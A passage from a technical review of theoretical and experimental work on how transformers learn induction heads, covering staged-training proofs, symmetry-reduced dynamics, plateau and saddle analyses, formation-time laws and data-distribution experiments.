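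$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{P_{x_j x_i}}{\pi_{x_i}}\right] - 1 .$$

The stationary probability appears in the denominator because the network still predicts roughly by token frequency. For the true parent, the pair $(x,y)$ occurs with probability $\pi_x P_{xy}$, and the expression becomes

$$g_{i,p(i)} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{x,y} \frac{\pi_x P_{xy}^2}{\pi_y}\Big] - 1 .$$

This is the chi-squared mutual information between the token and its parent, a measure of dependence that is zero only if the two are independent. For the 40/60 chain from the first section, it is 1/16.

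To prove that attention concentrates on the parent, Nichani and colleagues first show that $g_{ij}$ is at most the average of two such measures, the dependence of $x_i$ on its parent and the dependence of $x_i$ on $x_j$. By the data-processing inequality, if $x_j$ is connected to $x_i$ only through the parent, it can't be more informative about $x_i$ than the parent is. Under their assumptions, it is strictly less informative, so $g_{ij}$ is largest at $j = p(i)$. The parent keeps this advantage as the attention changes, until position $i$ attends almost only to its parent. For positions without a parent, $g_{ij}$ is practically zero and attention stays even.

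With two states and $p(i) = i-1$, the formula gives $g_{ij} = \lambda^{n+1}$ for a token $n$ steps back, the same power as in the minimal model. If both free entries of the matrix are uniform, $g_{ij}$ averages 1/6 for one step back, 0 for two and 1/15 for three, so the odd/even pattern doesn't depend on leaving out the softmax.

Training $A^{(2)}$ in the second stage then strengthens the matching, as raising $b$ did in the hand-built circuit. For Markov chains whose transition probabilities all exceed $\gamma/k$, the loss ends within order $\log T / T^{c\gamma}$ of the minimum, where $c$ is an unspecified constant. The proof requires sequences that are long compared with a power of the number of states, whereas Bietti and colleagues' proof requires a vocabulary that is large compared with the sequence length. The trained network also works on chains unlike those in training if their transition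 probabilities aren't too small.

In experiments, Nichani and colleagues trained all the blocks, starting from zero, and the weights ended up in the pattern the proof predicts. Attention to the true parent averaged 0.84 over 20 random graphs with 20 positions, so the outcome doesn't require staging. The weights must have been learned in a different order at first, though, because when the output matrix is zero, it is the only one that receives a gradient. The proof avoids this problem by fixing the output matrix at its final value.

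Ekbote and colleagues adapted the argument to relative positions in *What One Cannot, Two Can*. Their reduced model has one trained score for each distance, instead of one for each pair of positions, and a single number for the matching strength in the second layer. They first train the distance scores without layer normalization, then freeze those scores, restore the normalization and train the matching strength. The bound on the final loss has the same form. They assume that the MLP between the layers already works perfectly. This assumption is harmless for chains of order 1, because the second layer needs only the current token, which a skip connection provides.

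### Selecting several parents

If a token has several parents, the first layer needs to assign different heads to different parents. Nichani and colleagues left this case open because identical heads receive identical gradients. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, addressed it with a network that has a feed-forward layer between the two attention layers. Each head copies a mixture of the last $M$ tokens. The feed-forward layer has a weight $c_S$ for every small set $S$ of heads. If each head copies one token, the similarity between an earlier position and the last one is

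$$\sum_S p_S\, \mathbf{1}[\text{the copied tokens agree for every head in } S], \qquad p_S = \frac{c_S^2}{\sum_{S'} c_{S'}^2}.$$

The feed-forward layer therefore selects which tokens have to match. A number $a$ multiplies the similarity before the softmax of the second attention layer. In this proof, training has three stages, each of which changes only one group of weights:

| Stage | Trained weights | Result | How the remaining error or weight changes |
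|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $c_S$ in the feed-forward layer | one set $S^*$ dominates | error falls exponentially |
| 2 | position scores of the first-layer heads | each head in $S^*$ copies one token | error falls polynomially |
| 3 | $a$ in the second attention layer | matching becomes sharper | growth slows down |

In the first stage, $\log c_S^2$ grows at a rate that depends on a modified chi-squared mutual information, which measures how much information the tokens in $S$ carry about the next one but discounts sets that rarely match. When all contexts are equally common among $k$ states, the discount multiplies the mutual information by $1/k^{|S|}$. For example, suppose $k = 2$, the token two steps back has a mutual information of 0.20 with the next token, and the last two tokens together have 0.30. The discounted values are 0.10 and 0.075, so the feed-forward layer selects only the token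 two steps back, although the chain has order 2. This can be sensible in a short sequence, where exact matches of long contexts are rare. With a single parent, the rule selects that parent, in agreement with Nichani and colleagues.

To break the symmetry between heads, Chen and colleagues assume that each head starts with a preference for a different distance. They call this asymmetry slight, but for three heads and a window of three tokens, it requires each head to place at least 98.9% of its attention on its assigned token before training begins. The heads can therefore copy tokens almost perfectly from the start, and the second stage only removes the last percent or so of error. The theorem explains how training selects among the copied tokens much better than how a previous-token head forms.

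The guarantee for the third stage ends when $a$ reaches $\tfrac18\log T$. In a sequence of 100 tokens, a full match then gets only about 1.8 times the weight of a position with no match. The bound on the remaining difference from exact matching shrinks as $T^{-1/8}$, so, ignoring constants, it falls to 0.1 only when the sequence has a hundred million tokens. In a simulation with two states, two parents and sequences of 100 tokens, the weights went through the predicted stages, and $a$ was still rising at the end.

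### Why staging leaves the plateau unexplained

All these results use the population loss, so they assume unlimited data. They also differ in what they supply in advance and in the order in which they train the parts:

| Proof | Order of training | Supplied in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues, curriculum | mainly $W_k$, then $v$ and $W_k$ | equal weights at the start, a change of data, full weight decay |
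| Nichani and colleagues | first layer, then second | weak matching of identical tokens, correct output matrix |
| *What One Cannot, Two Can* | first layer, then matching strength | form of the matching, a perfect MLP, correct output matrix |
| Chen and colleagues | feed-forward layer, first layer, matching strength | heads that already copy different tokens, very weak matching |

The different orders are compatible. Nichani and colleagues can train the first layer first because their second layer already slightly favors matching identical tokens, whereas in the minimal model the first gradient step has to produce that preference. Like Bietti and colleagues' proof, these proofs don't derive the order starting from a fully untrained model.

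The length of each stage is again not determined, because the learning rates can be chosen freely. Halving $\beta_0$ makes Nichani and colleagues' first stage about twice as long, but doubling the learning rate for that stage cancels the delay. When all layers share a learning rate, $\beta$ also changes while the first layer is learning, so the duration depends on how $\beta$ and the first layer's weights grow together.

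Chen and colleagues argue that their three stages should also arise in joint training because the exponential, polynomial and logarithmic rates are so different, and they report that it converges similarly. But they derive the rates with $a$ frozen near zero during the first two stages. The feed-forward weights and the heads both learn at a speed proportional to $a$, while the gradient for $a$ has no such factor. Unless the feed-forward weights start very small, $a$ would probably start growing first in joint training and speed up learning in the other parts.

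Staged training can itself produce a plateau. With $\beta_0$ or $a$ close to zero, the second layer attends almost evenly to the whole sequence, so the network predicts by token frequency. This continues however well the first layer learns, because the matching strength is frozen. The loss therefore stays near the unigram level until the last stage starts, and then it falls. The curve looks much like those from ordinary training, but the length of the plateau depends on when the schedule unfreezes the second layer.

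## Theories of the full training path

To predict how long the plateau lasts, we have to model all the parts of the network training together from initialization. The equations are normally intractable because thousands of weights affect one another's gradients. But the synthetic tasks are highly symmetric, which keeps most combinations of weights at zero throughout training. We can then follow the few remaining combinations from the start of training until the circuit is fully formed.

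### Reducing the weights to 19 numbers

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* uses a simpler task than the Markov chain. Each sequence lists $N$ items, each followed by its label, and then repeats one item as a query. The network has to output that item's label, which occurs only once in the context. Items and labels are new random vectors in every sequence, so the network can't store them in its weights. Each item and its label also share a random position vector, which appears unchanged in the item and with its two halves swapped in the label. This lets the first layer learn to link a label to the item before it.

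The network is a concatenating transformer with two single-head attention layers and a linear output layer. If each vector has $D$ numbers, the network has $28D^2$ weights, or 28,672 for $D = 32$. Training minimizes the squared distance between the output and the correct label. The paper proves that if all weights start at zero and training follows the population loss, the weights change along only 19 directions, however large $D$ and $N$ are.

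The proof relies on the fact that rotating all items and labels in the same way leaves the data distribution unchanged, so it must leave the average gradient unchanged too. Let $G$ be the gradient for a block of weights that compares two token vectors. A rotation or reflection $E$ of the data turns $G$ into $EGE^\top$, so $G = EGE^\top$ for every $E$. In two dimensions,

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} g_{11} & g_{12} \\ g_{21} & g_{22} \end{pmatrix}.$$

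Flipping the sign of the first coordinate flips the signs of $g_{12}$ and $g_{21}$, so both must be zero. Swapping the two coordinates exchanges $g_{11}$ and $g_{22}$, so they must be equal. The gradient is therefore a multiple of the identity matrix, so one number describes the block instead of $D^2$.

For blocks that compare a token with a position, flipping the signs of all position vectors and leaving the tokens alone shows that the gradient equals its own negative, so it is zero. Blocks that compare two positions have two numbers, one for equal position vectors and one for vectors with swapped halves. The first layer therefore has three numbers in total. The second layer has 12 because each of its inputs also contains a copied token and a copied position. The output layer has four. Weights of zero fit this pattern, and each update preserves it.

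### Three numbers that make an induction head

Only three of the 19 numbers grew large when the researchers trained the network with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. They correspond to the three parts of the circuit:

- The previous-token strength $d$ makes each label attend to the item before it.
- The matching strength $b$ makes the query attend to positions into which the first layer has copied the same item.
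- The output strength $g$ turns the attended label into the prediction.

The researchers then trained the network with only these three numbers free to change. The induction head still formed, even slightly earlier, so the other 16 numbers are neither necessary nor helpful. They also trained a conventional attention-only transformer with AdamW. Its first layer's attention, second layer's attention and output layer each had one dominant pattern, and these were the same three operations, so the pattern doesn't seem to be an artefact of the concatenating design.

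To calculate how the numbers grow, the paper adds some assumptions. All vectors are orthogonal and have length one, no position attends to itself, and the query always repeats the last item. (The network can't exploit this last assumption by memorizing a position, because the position vectors are random.) Training is continuous with a learning rate of 1. At the last label, the first layer gives the item before it the share

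$$p = \frac{e^d}{e^d + 2N - 2}$$

of its attention. With $s = e^{bp}$, the second layer gives the correct label the share $s/(s+2N-1)$, and the loss is

$$L = g^2\,\frac{s^2 + 2N - 1}{(s + 2N - 1)^2} - 2g\,\frac{s}{s + 2N - 1} + 1 .$$

For large $N$ and before attention has become sharp, the derivatives simplify to

$$\frac{dg}{dt} \approx \frac{1-g}{N}, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} \approx \frac{g\,e^d}{2N^2}, \qquad \frac{dd}{dt} \approx b\,\frac{db}{dt} .$$

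The matching strength can't grow while $g = 0$, and the previous-token strength can't grow while $b = 0$. Only the output strength has a gradient at the start, because uniform attention averages the whole context, and the correct label has weight $1/2N$ in that average.

The $N^2$ in the speed of $b$ comes from two small fractions. Under uniform attention, the query item makes up only about $1/2N$ of the mixture that the first layer stores at the correct label, and the second layer gives that label only about $1/2N$ of its attention. Raising $b$ therefore improves the prediction by an amount proportional to their product. The paper proves that $g$, $b$ and $d$ reach 1/2 in this order, $g$ after a time proportional to $N$, and $b$ and $d$ after times proportional to $N^2$.

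In the simplified equations, the output strength reaches 1/2 at about $0.7N$. After that, $d \approx b^2/2$, so $b$ reaches 1/2 at about $0.96N^2$ and $d$ at about $1.7N^2$. For $N = 100$, these times are roughly 70, 9,700 and 17,200.

The paper counts the induction head as formed once all three numbers exceed 1/2, but the circuit barely works at that point. With $N = 100$, the second layer then gives the correct label 0.504% of its attention, up from 0.500% at the start. The loss is still about 0.995, where it has been since $g$ approached 1. But as $d$ grows, it speeds up the growth of $b$, which in turn speeds up $d$. In the simplified equations, both numbers diverge at time about $2.5N^2$, which is when the loss drops sharply. The time to the visible drop is therefore also quadratic in $N$, with a larger constant, and the feedback between the layers explains why the drop is short compared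 with the plateau.

The measured times approached a quadratic curve as $N$ increased. In these runs, the network had only the three free numbers and the data met the theorem's assumptions, so the experiment tests the calculation but not how much the law depends on those assumptions.

### The unigram plateau as a saddle

At the plateau in the Markov-chain task, the network already has a useful unigram predictor, whereas in the item-label task an average of the context gives almost no information about the answer. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) explains how the network leaves the plateau in the Markov-chain task. Much of the paper concerns training on a limited set of chains, but this theory assumes a new chain for every sequence. Each chain has ten states, with transition probabilities drawn from a uniform Dirichlet prior.

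Gibson and colleagues also start from the symmetry that renaming the states leaves the distribution of chains unchanged. A matrix that compares states therefore needs only two values, one for equal states and one for different states. Adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the softmax, so only the difference between the two values matters. Comparing tokens therefore takes one number in the first layer and four in the second, where the query and the key can each use either the original token or the copied mixture. The prediction is a weighted average of four paths through the network. Because the weights sum to one, they add three free numbers, for a total of eight. Each layer also has a trained score for each distance.

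| Path | Output | On the unigram plateau | In the finished circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | current token | weight 0 | weight 0 |
| First layer | tokens that layer 1 attends to | unigram frequencies, weight 1/3 | weight 0 |
| Second layer | tokens that layer 2 attends to | unigram frequencies, weight 1/3 | bigram frequencies, weight 1 |
| Both layers | layer-1 mixtures at the positions that layer 2 attends to | unigram frequencies, weight 1/3 | weight 0 |

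The direct path predicts that the current token will repeat. This is a bad guess on average, so training quickly reduces the path's weight to zero. The network then stays at the unigram predictor for a long time before its loss drops abruptly. Most of the attention parameters stay at zero throughout training. The two that matter are again a previous-token strength $d$, now the first layer's score for one step back, and a matching strength $b$, used to compare the current token with the mixtures from the first layer.

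We can see why learning is slow on the plateau by letting $d$ be small. At position $i$, the first layer gives the preceding token a weight of about $(1+d)/i$ and every other token about $1/i$. In a long sequence, an even average of many tokens is close to the stationary distribution $\pi$. If we replace the even part of the attention with $\pi$, the share of the current token $x$ in the mixture at position $i$ is

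$$\pi_x + \frac{d}{i}\big(\mathbf{1}[x_{i-1} = x] - \pi_x\big).$$

The second layer multiplies this share by $b$ to get its score. The term $b\pi_x$ is the same at every position, so the softmax ignores it. The rest is proportional to $bd$, and so is the change in the loss:

$$L(b,d) \approx L_{\text{unigram}} - \kappa\, b\, d, \qquad \kappa > 0 .$$

Matching in the second layer helps only if the first layer favours the preceding token, and what the first layer copies goes unused unless the second layer matches, so the point $b = d = 0$ is a saddle. The gradient there is zero, and the loss falls if $b$ and $d$ have the same sign but rises if their signs differ. A network that started near this point would leave it slowly, towards positive values if $b + d$ was positive at the start and towards negative values otherwise. Negative values don't lead to an induction head. The second layer would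 give little weight to positions whose mixtures contain the current token, and the first layer would give little weight to the preceding token, which can help only a little because attention weights can't fall below zero.

### Two small slopes

In Gibson and colleagues' experiments, training consistently went towards positive values. They attribute this to the plateau sloping slightly in both directions, which the approximation above does not show.

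The slope for $b$ comes from the weak trace of the preceding token that uniform attention already copies, as in Bietti and colleagues' second gradient step. If B often follows A, the mixtures at positions that hold a B contain slightly more A than others do, so matching shifts attention towards likely successors of A even while $d = 0$. Position $i$ contributes an amount proportional to $1/i$, and the contributions add up to the harmonic sum $H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$, which is about $\ln N + 0.58$. How much each match helps depends on the chains through

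$$I = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_x \pi_x^2 \Big(\sum_y \frac{P_{xy}^2}{\pi_y} - 1\Big)\Big],$$

which is positive unless successive tokens are independent.

The slope for $d$ has a different origin. It comes mainly from the path that directly outputs the tokens the first layer attends to, and this path plays no part in the finished circuit. On average, the token before the current one is slightly more likely to come next than its frequency suggests. In two-state chains, as the odd/even pattern showed, tokens two steps apart tend to be equal whether the chain repeats or alternates. Attending one step back thus improves the direct prediction a little. The size of the effect is

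$$F_1 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_x (P^2)_{xx}\Big] - 1 = \frac{k-1}{k^2\alpha + k}$$

for $k$ states and Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$. For the 40/60 chain from the first section, the quantities inside the two averages give $I = 0.03$ and $F_1 = 1/16$.

Each of the two relevant paths has weight 1/3, so near the plateau

$$\frac{db}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{dd}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3N}.$$

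With ten states and $\alpha = 1$, $F_1$ is 0.082, and $I$ is nearly the same by a rough calculation. For $N = 1{,}024$, $H_N$ is about 7.5, so $b$ at first grows about seven times as fast as $d$. Both slopes are tiny because of the factor $1/N$, so the unigram predictor is a near-stationary point (weights at which the gradient is almost zero). Once $b$ and $d$ are of order 1, the exponentials in the softmax make the loss fall steeply, and the network quickly reaches the bigram predictor.

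According to this theory, the previous-token head starts to form for a reason unrelated to its later function. Gibson and colleagues tested this by resampling the second-to-last token of each sequence, which destroys its relation to the token the network has to predict but preserves the long-range statistics. The matching strength still grew in proportion to training time $t$. The previous-token strength, which grew in proportion to $t$ on the original data, now grew in proportion to $t^2$.

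The saddle term predicts this change. Without a slope of its own, $d$ grows at a rate proportional to $b$, which is proportional to $t$. The same relation, $d \approx b^2/2$, holds in the item-label task, where the previous-token strength also has no slope of its own. The circuit can still form without this slope, since Gibson and colleagues measured formation times in the altered setting too. The experiment is strong evidence for the mechanism because it changes one cause and tests a specific prediction about the growth curve, which fitting the loss alone could not do.

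### How long the plateau lasts

Since $b$ grows faster, its slope determines the formation time. If the network has to predict only the token after the whole sequence, the time is proportional to

$$\frac{N}{H_N} \approx \frac{N}{\log N}.$$

In autoregressive training, the network predicts the next token at every position, so the gradient averages the slopes for all context lengths $n$ up to $N$. Short contexts have much steeper slopes, because $H_n/n$ decreases with $n$. The sum of $H_n/n$ grows as $(\log N)^2/2$, so the formation time becomes proportional to

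$$\Big(\frac1N \sum_{n=1}^N \frac{H_n}{n}\Big)^{-1} \approx \frac{2N}{(\log N)^2}.$$

The measured times followed $N/\log N$ in both the eight-parameter network and a more standard two-layer transformer without the first MLP, which Gibson and colleagues trained on the final prediction using stochastic gradient descent with momentum. The law for autoregressive training also held with learned embeddings and full query, key and value matrices, as long as the model had relative position biases and was trained with stochastic gradient descent.

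The predictions do not match training with more sophisticated optimizers and position encodings. This is a serious limitation, because Gibson and colleagues' own main experiments use AdamW and rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Edelman and colleagues also trained their transformers with AdamW. One likely reason for the mismatch is that AdamW divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. A small but steady gradient can then produce updates of normal size, so the factor $1/N$ need not slow training as much. The theory explains which directions lead out of the plateau better than it predicts how many steps a typical transformer will take to leave it.

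### Invariant sets

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) extends the 19-number result to a broad class of tasks. In these tasks, the context consists of short blocks of tokens, and the network has to continue the last block. The item-label task is one example, with two tokens per block. Others are predicting from longer in-context n-grams and chaining several lookups, where each answer becomes the next query.

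Their theorem describes an invariant set, a set of weight settings that training never leaves once it is inside. Within the set, the matrix that compares queries with keys is a weighted sum of a few elementary operations. These operations can match a token with itself or a fixed partner, and a position with itself or an earlier one in the same block. In later layers, each operation can also use the outputs of previous heads. The proof again uses symmetry. Consistently renaming the tokens or shifting the positions of the blocks leaves the data distribution unchanged, so the average gradient can't move the weights out of the set.

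For two layers with one head each and blocks of two tokens, the set has 28 dimensions: four in the first attention layer, 16 in the second and eight in the output layer. That is nine more than in the item-label result, and all nine involve the fixed partners. These are pairs of tokens that go together in every sequence, so the network can learn them in its weights.

The result assumes the population loss, orthogonal embeddings, merged query and key matrices, and fixed value and output matrices in every head. Musat and colleagues don't prove that training moves the weights towards the set from outside, where a randomly initialized network starts. They only observed that the weights became more aligned with the set during training.

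In their experiments on the two-layer network, four directions accounted for most of the learning. Three were the previous-token, matching and output strengths, and the fourth predicted the current token's fixed partner. When the researchers projected the weights back onto these four directions after every update, the network learned much as it did without the projection. The fourth direction grew first, as in Bietti and colleagues' task, where the feed-forward layer learned the global bigrams first.

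As in that task, whatever the network already predicts well from its weights provides little gradient for the induction head. Let $f_r$ be the share of queries that are rare tokens without a partner, and $f_v$ the share of the remaining queries whose successor in this context differs from the usual partner. Musat and colleagues prove that the induction head's gradient shrinks to approximately

$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v$$

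times its original size. With $f_r = 0.2$ and $f_v = 0.1$, the factor is 0.28. If it applied throughout training, the induction head would take about 3.6 times as long to form.

### How initialization selects a circuit

A three-layer network with one head per layer can place the previous-token head in layer 1 and the induction head in layer 2 or 3, or the previous-token head in layer 2 and the induction head in layer 3. Musat and colleagues varied the initial values of two matching strengths, $b_{12}$ and $b_{23}$, and recorded which circuit the network learned. Here $b_{12}$ is how strongly layer 2 matches what layer 1 has copied, and $b_{23}$ is how strongly layer 3 matches what layer 2 has copied.

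Which circuit formed seemed to depend on the initial matching strengths of competing circuits as well as its own. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to form when its own strength, $b_{23}$, started out large. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need both its own strength, $b_{12}$, and $b_{23}$ to start out large. A large initial $b_{12}$ also seemed to help the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which doesn't use it.

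Musat and colleagues suggest that this pattern reflects which circuits can share parts. The two circuits that start in layer 1 share a previous-token head, so they can develop together. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 requires a previous-token head in layer 2, which conflicts with both. A large $b_{23}$ may therefore help the circuit in layers 1 and 2 indirectly, by strengthening a competitor of the circuit in layers 1 and 3. Consistent with this explanation, the boundaries between winning circuits were sharp when the circuits were incompatible and gradual when they were compatible. Musat and colleagues present the explanation as tentative, and the experiment varied only two starting strengths in a simplified network.

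Deeper networks also use some directions that they don't strictly need. Musat and colleagues trained deeper networks on a task with two chained lookups, projected the trained weights onto the invariant set and removed every direction that didn't affect performance. The remaining circuits included directions that weren't needed for the lookups but slightly improved accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens. The three-number description is therefore more exact for two-layer networks than for deeper ones.

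### Why the theories disagree about time

In both theories of joint training, the matching strength grows before the previous-token strength. In the item-label task, the output strength grows first, which agrees with Bietti and colleagues' freezing experiments. In Gibson and colleagues' network, each path already predicts the tokens it retrieves. The network therefore doesn't have to learn the output, and their theory starts where the first stage of the item-label theory ends.

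The formation times, in contrast, are very different:

| Theory | Training signal | Formation time | Increase if the context becomes four times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* | final prediction | $N^2$ | 16-fold |
| Gibson and colleagues | final prediction | $N/\log N$ | about 3.3-fold |
| Gibson and colleagues | every position | $2N/(\log N)^2$ | about 2.7-fold |

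The last column assumes an increase from 256 to 1,024 tokens for the Markov chains, and uses the exact harmonic sums.

None of the papers compares these laws, but their formulas suggest an explanation. In the item-label task, only one position holds the answer, however long the context is. In a Markov chain with $k$ states, the current token has occurred about $N/k$ times, so the number of useful positions grows with the length. In both theories, a match at position $i$ contributes to the slope of $b$ in proportion to $1/N$, the attention it gets from the second layer, and to $1/i$, the share of its predecessor in the first layer's mixture. The slope of $b$ should therefore be roughly proportional to

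$$\frac1N \sum_{\text{matches } i} \frac1i .$$

| Matches in the context | Slope of $b$ | Inferred formation time |
|---|---|---|
| one, at the end | $1/N^2$ | $N^2$ |
| one, at a random position | $(\log N)/N^2$ | $N^2/\log N$ |
| a fixed share of all positions | $(\log N)/N$ | $N/\log N$ |

The first and last rows reproduce the two published laws for training on the final prediction. The middle row is an inference about the item-label task without the assumption that the query repeats the last item. For 100 pairs, a direct calculation of the initial gradient shows that $b$ would start to grow about 5.6 times as fast if the query were equally likely to repeat any item. The assumption therefore affects the law, but only by a logarithmic factor.

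Gibson and colleagues' formula offers another check. When all states are about equally common and the prior is uniform, $I$ is roughly $1/k$ for large $k$. The slope of $b$ is then about

$$\frac{\log N}{3kN} = \frac{N}{k}\cdot\frac{\log N}{3N^2},$$

which is proportional to the number of matches, $N/k$. If the number of states grew in step with the length, so that each token kept recurring about equally often, the formation time would be proportional to $N^2/\log N$, as in the middle row. The number of matches thus accounts for the factor of $N$ between the laws, and the positions of the matches account for the logarithm.

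The closest published support is from Musat and colleagues, who prove that the gradient for the induction head is $m$ times as large when the relevant pair occurs $m$ times in the context as when it occurs once. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the comparison, because it requires $m$ to be much smaller than the number of pairs, whereas in a Markov chain the matches are a fixed share of the sequence. A direct test would keep the context length constant and change only the number and positions of the matches. Measured formation times for a related recall task, discussed later, follow a power law, but a power law alone wouldn't distinguish this explanation from others.

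## Experiments on how the data distribution makes learning abrupt

A network can often predict a token either from its weights or from the context, and the training data influence which it learns to use. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied this with images and labels instead of text so they could control how often and where each item occurred.

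### Burstiness, rare classes and skewed frequencies

Their images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 examples of each. A training sequence contained eight images, each followed by its label, and then a query image whose label a 12-layer transformer had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize which label went with which character. In bursty sequences, the query's character also appeared three times in the context, so the network could copy the label instead. A second character also appeared three times, so the network couldn't just pick the most common label. For the other sequences, the researchers drew all the characters at random from 1,600, so the query's character appeared in the context only about 0.5% of the time.

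They tested the two abilities separately. For in-context learning, the context contained two new characters, four times each, with randomly assigned labels. For in-weights learning, the query was a familiar character that wasn't in the context.

More bursty sequences in training improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 had the same effects, and the network learned in context only when the data had both burstiness and many classes. Having more classes makes each one rarer, but this only partly explains the weaker in-weights learning, which was still slower with 1,600 classes when the number of exposures per class was equal. In-context learning also improved when the images within a class varied more, and when a class had several possible labels but kept the same one throughout a sequence.

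In these experiments, all classes were equally common, and no network was good at both kinds of learning. Chan and colleagues then used a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the class with rank $r$ is proportional to $1/r^s$. They had 12,800 classes, including rotated and mirrored characters. The ten most common classes make up 0.08% of the draws for $s = 0$, 29% for $s = 1$, and 94% for $s = 2$. Without any skew, the network learned only in context, and with too much skew it lost that ability. At $s = 1$, it learned in context and also memorized the ten most common classes. It did not memorize the rare classes at any exponent. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow a Zipf distribution with an exponent of about 1, though Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may depend on the training setup.

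Recurrent networks of the same size, including LSTMs, never learned in context on these data. Some networks that process tokens one at a time can learn in context, though, since Mamba solved the Markov-chain task. The data-distribution experiments measured only accuracy, so they couldn't show which circuit the transformers had learned.

### The same effects in two layers

Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, reproduced these effects in a network small enough to analyse. It has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer classifier. Random vectors replace the images. Each class $k$ has a fixed vector $\mu_k$, and an item of that class is

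$$x = \frac{\mu_k + \varepsilon\,\eta}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}},$$

where $\eta$ is new noise for each item. The dot product of two items from the same class is about $1/(1+\varepsilon^2)$, which is 0.99 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 0.5 for $\varepsilon = 1$.

| Parameter | Meaning | Usual value |
|---|---|---|
| $K$ | number of classes | 256 to 1,024 |
| $M$ | number of labels, shared among the classes | 32 |
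| $N$ | item-label pairs in the context | 8 |
| $B$ | burstiness: items per class in a sequence | 1 or 2 |
| $\varepsilon$ | variation within a class | 0.1 |
| $s$ | Zipf exponent of the class frequencies | 0 |

Raising $K$, $B$ or $\varepsilon$ favored in-context learning at the expense of in-weights learning, while $s = 1$ allowed both. Reddy suggests that the network learns the two solutions independently and at different speeds, until one or both have brought the loss close to zero. More classes and more variation slow memorization, while more copies in the context speed up in-context learning. With $s = 1$, the network can memorize the common classes before an induction head forms, and the rare classes still contribute enough loss for one to form. After that, little gradient remains for memorizing the rare classes. In Bietti and colleagues' trigger task, the early in-weights solution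 instead reduced the gradient available for learning the induction head.

The two kinds of learning also coexisted under a second condition, which doesn't require skewed frequencies. Reddy mixed two types of sequences. In one, the classes were new and had random labels, so the network could predict the label only from the context. In the other, the context wasn't guaranteed to contain a match, so the network could predict the label only from its weights. Neither solution alone can bring the loss to zero on this mixture.

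If the data included some sequences without a guaranteed match but none with new classes, the network always ended up memorizing. This seems to conflict with Chan and colleagues, who found strong in-context learning when 10% of sequences weren't bursty. But some of their networks also shifted from in-context to in-weights learning as training went on, so the difference may partly reflect how long each network trained relative to how hard its classes were to memorize.

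### How a plateau leads to a cliff

To study the timing, Reddy included many sequences with new classes, which made the network learn in context quickly. Accuracy on new classes first rose slowly and then jumped to 100%. Reddy distinguished the two phases using four measurements averaged over 1,000 test sequences. During the slow phase, the network increasingly predicted labels that occurred in the context, and the query attended more to labels in general. Choosing at random among the eight labels in the context raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. At the jump, first-layer attention to the preceding token and second-layer attention to the correct label increased together, which indicates an induction head.

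Reddy then tested whether the early changes were necessary. He replaced the two attention layers with three trained numbers: one for attending to the preceding token, one for matching and one for attending to labels in general. When he fixed the third at zero, the phase change still occurred. The other two numbers, together with the classifier, also reproduced all the effects of the data distribution.

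Predicting labels from the context mattered more. Reddy removed the benefit of doing so by setting $M = N = 8$, so that every context contained each label exactly once. Only two of six runs then found the in-context solution, and the other four slowly converged to a worse one.

A formula for the loss explains both results. Let $d$ and $b$ be the previous-token and matching strengths, as in the theories of the full training path, and let $g$ be how well the classifier has learned to recognize labels (Reddy writes $\beta_1$, $\alpha$ and $\xi$). For $B = 1$, the loss is

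$$\log\!\left(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (M-N)e^{-z'}\right),$$

$$z = g\,\frac{e^y-1}{e^y+2N}, \qquad z' = g\,\frac{e^y}{e^y+2N}, \qquad y = b\,\frac{e^d}{e^d+N}.$$

Here $z$ is the correct label's lead in score over the other labels in the context, and $z'$ is its lead over labels that are absent. The fraction in $y$ is the first layer's attention to the preceding token. It determines the second layer's attention, which in turn determines the scores, so a small change in $d$ passes through three exponential functions. Evaluating the formula for $M = 32$ and $N = 8$ shows the effect:

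| $g$ | $b$ | $d$ | Attention to preceding token | Attention to correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | any | – | – | 3.47 |
| 10 | 0 | any | – | 0.06 | 3.06 |
| 10 | 8 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 2.36 |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.02 |

Changing $d$ has no effect in the first two rows, but in the last three, raising it by 2 removes almost all of the loss.

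Training starts with all three numbers at zero, where only $g$ has a gradient. Its slope is

$$\frac{M-N}{M(2N+1)} = \frac{24}{32 \cdot 17} \approx 0.044 .$$

As in the item-label theory, $b$ can grow only after $g$, and $d$ only after $b$. Reddy's version adds a data-dependent reason for $g$ to grow, which is that recognizing labels already helps to exclude labels absent from the context.

If $M = N$, there are no absent labels to exclude, so the slope is zero. The network then starts at a saddle in $g$ and $b$, much like the one in $b$ and $d$ on the unigram plateau, and small fluctuations lead it either to an induction head or to the worse solution. The original two-layer network also learned reliably in context when $M > N$ but not when $M = N$. This is good evidence for the mechanism because the formula was much simpler than the network it was meant to describe.

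### Clamping parts of the circuit

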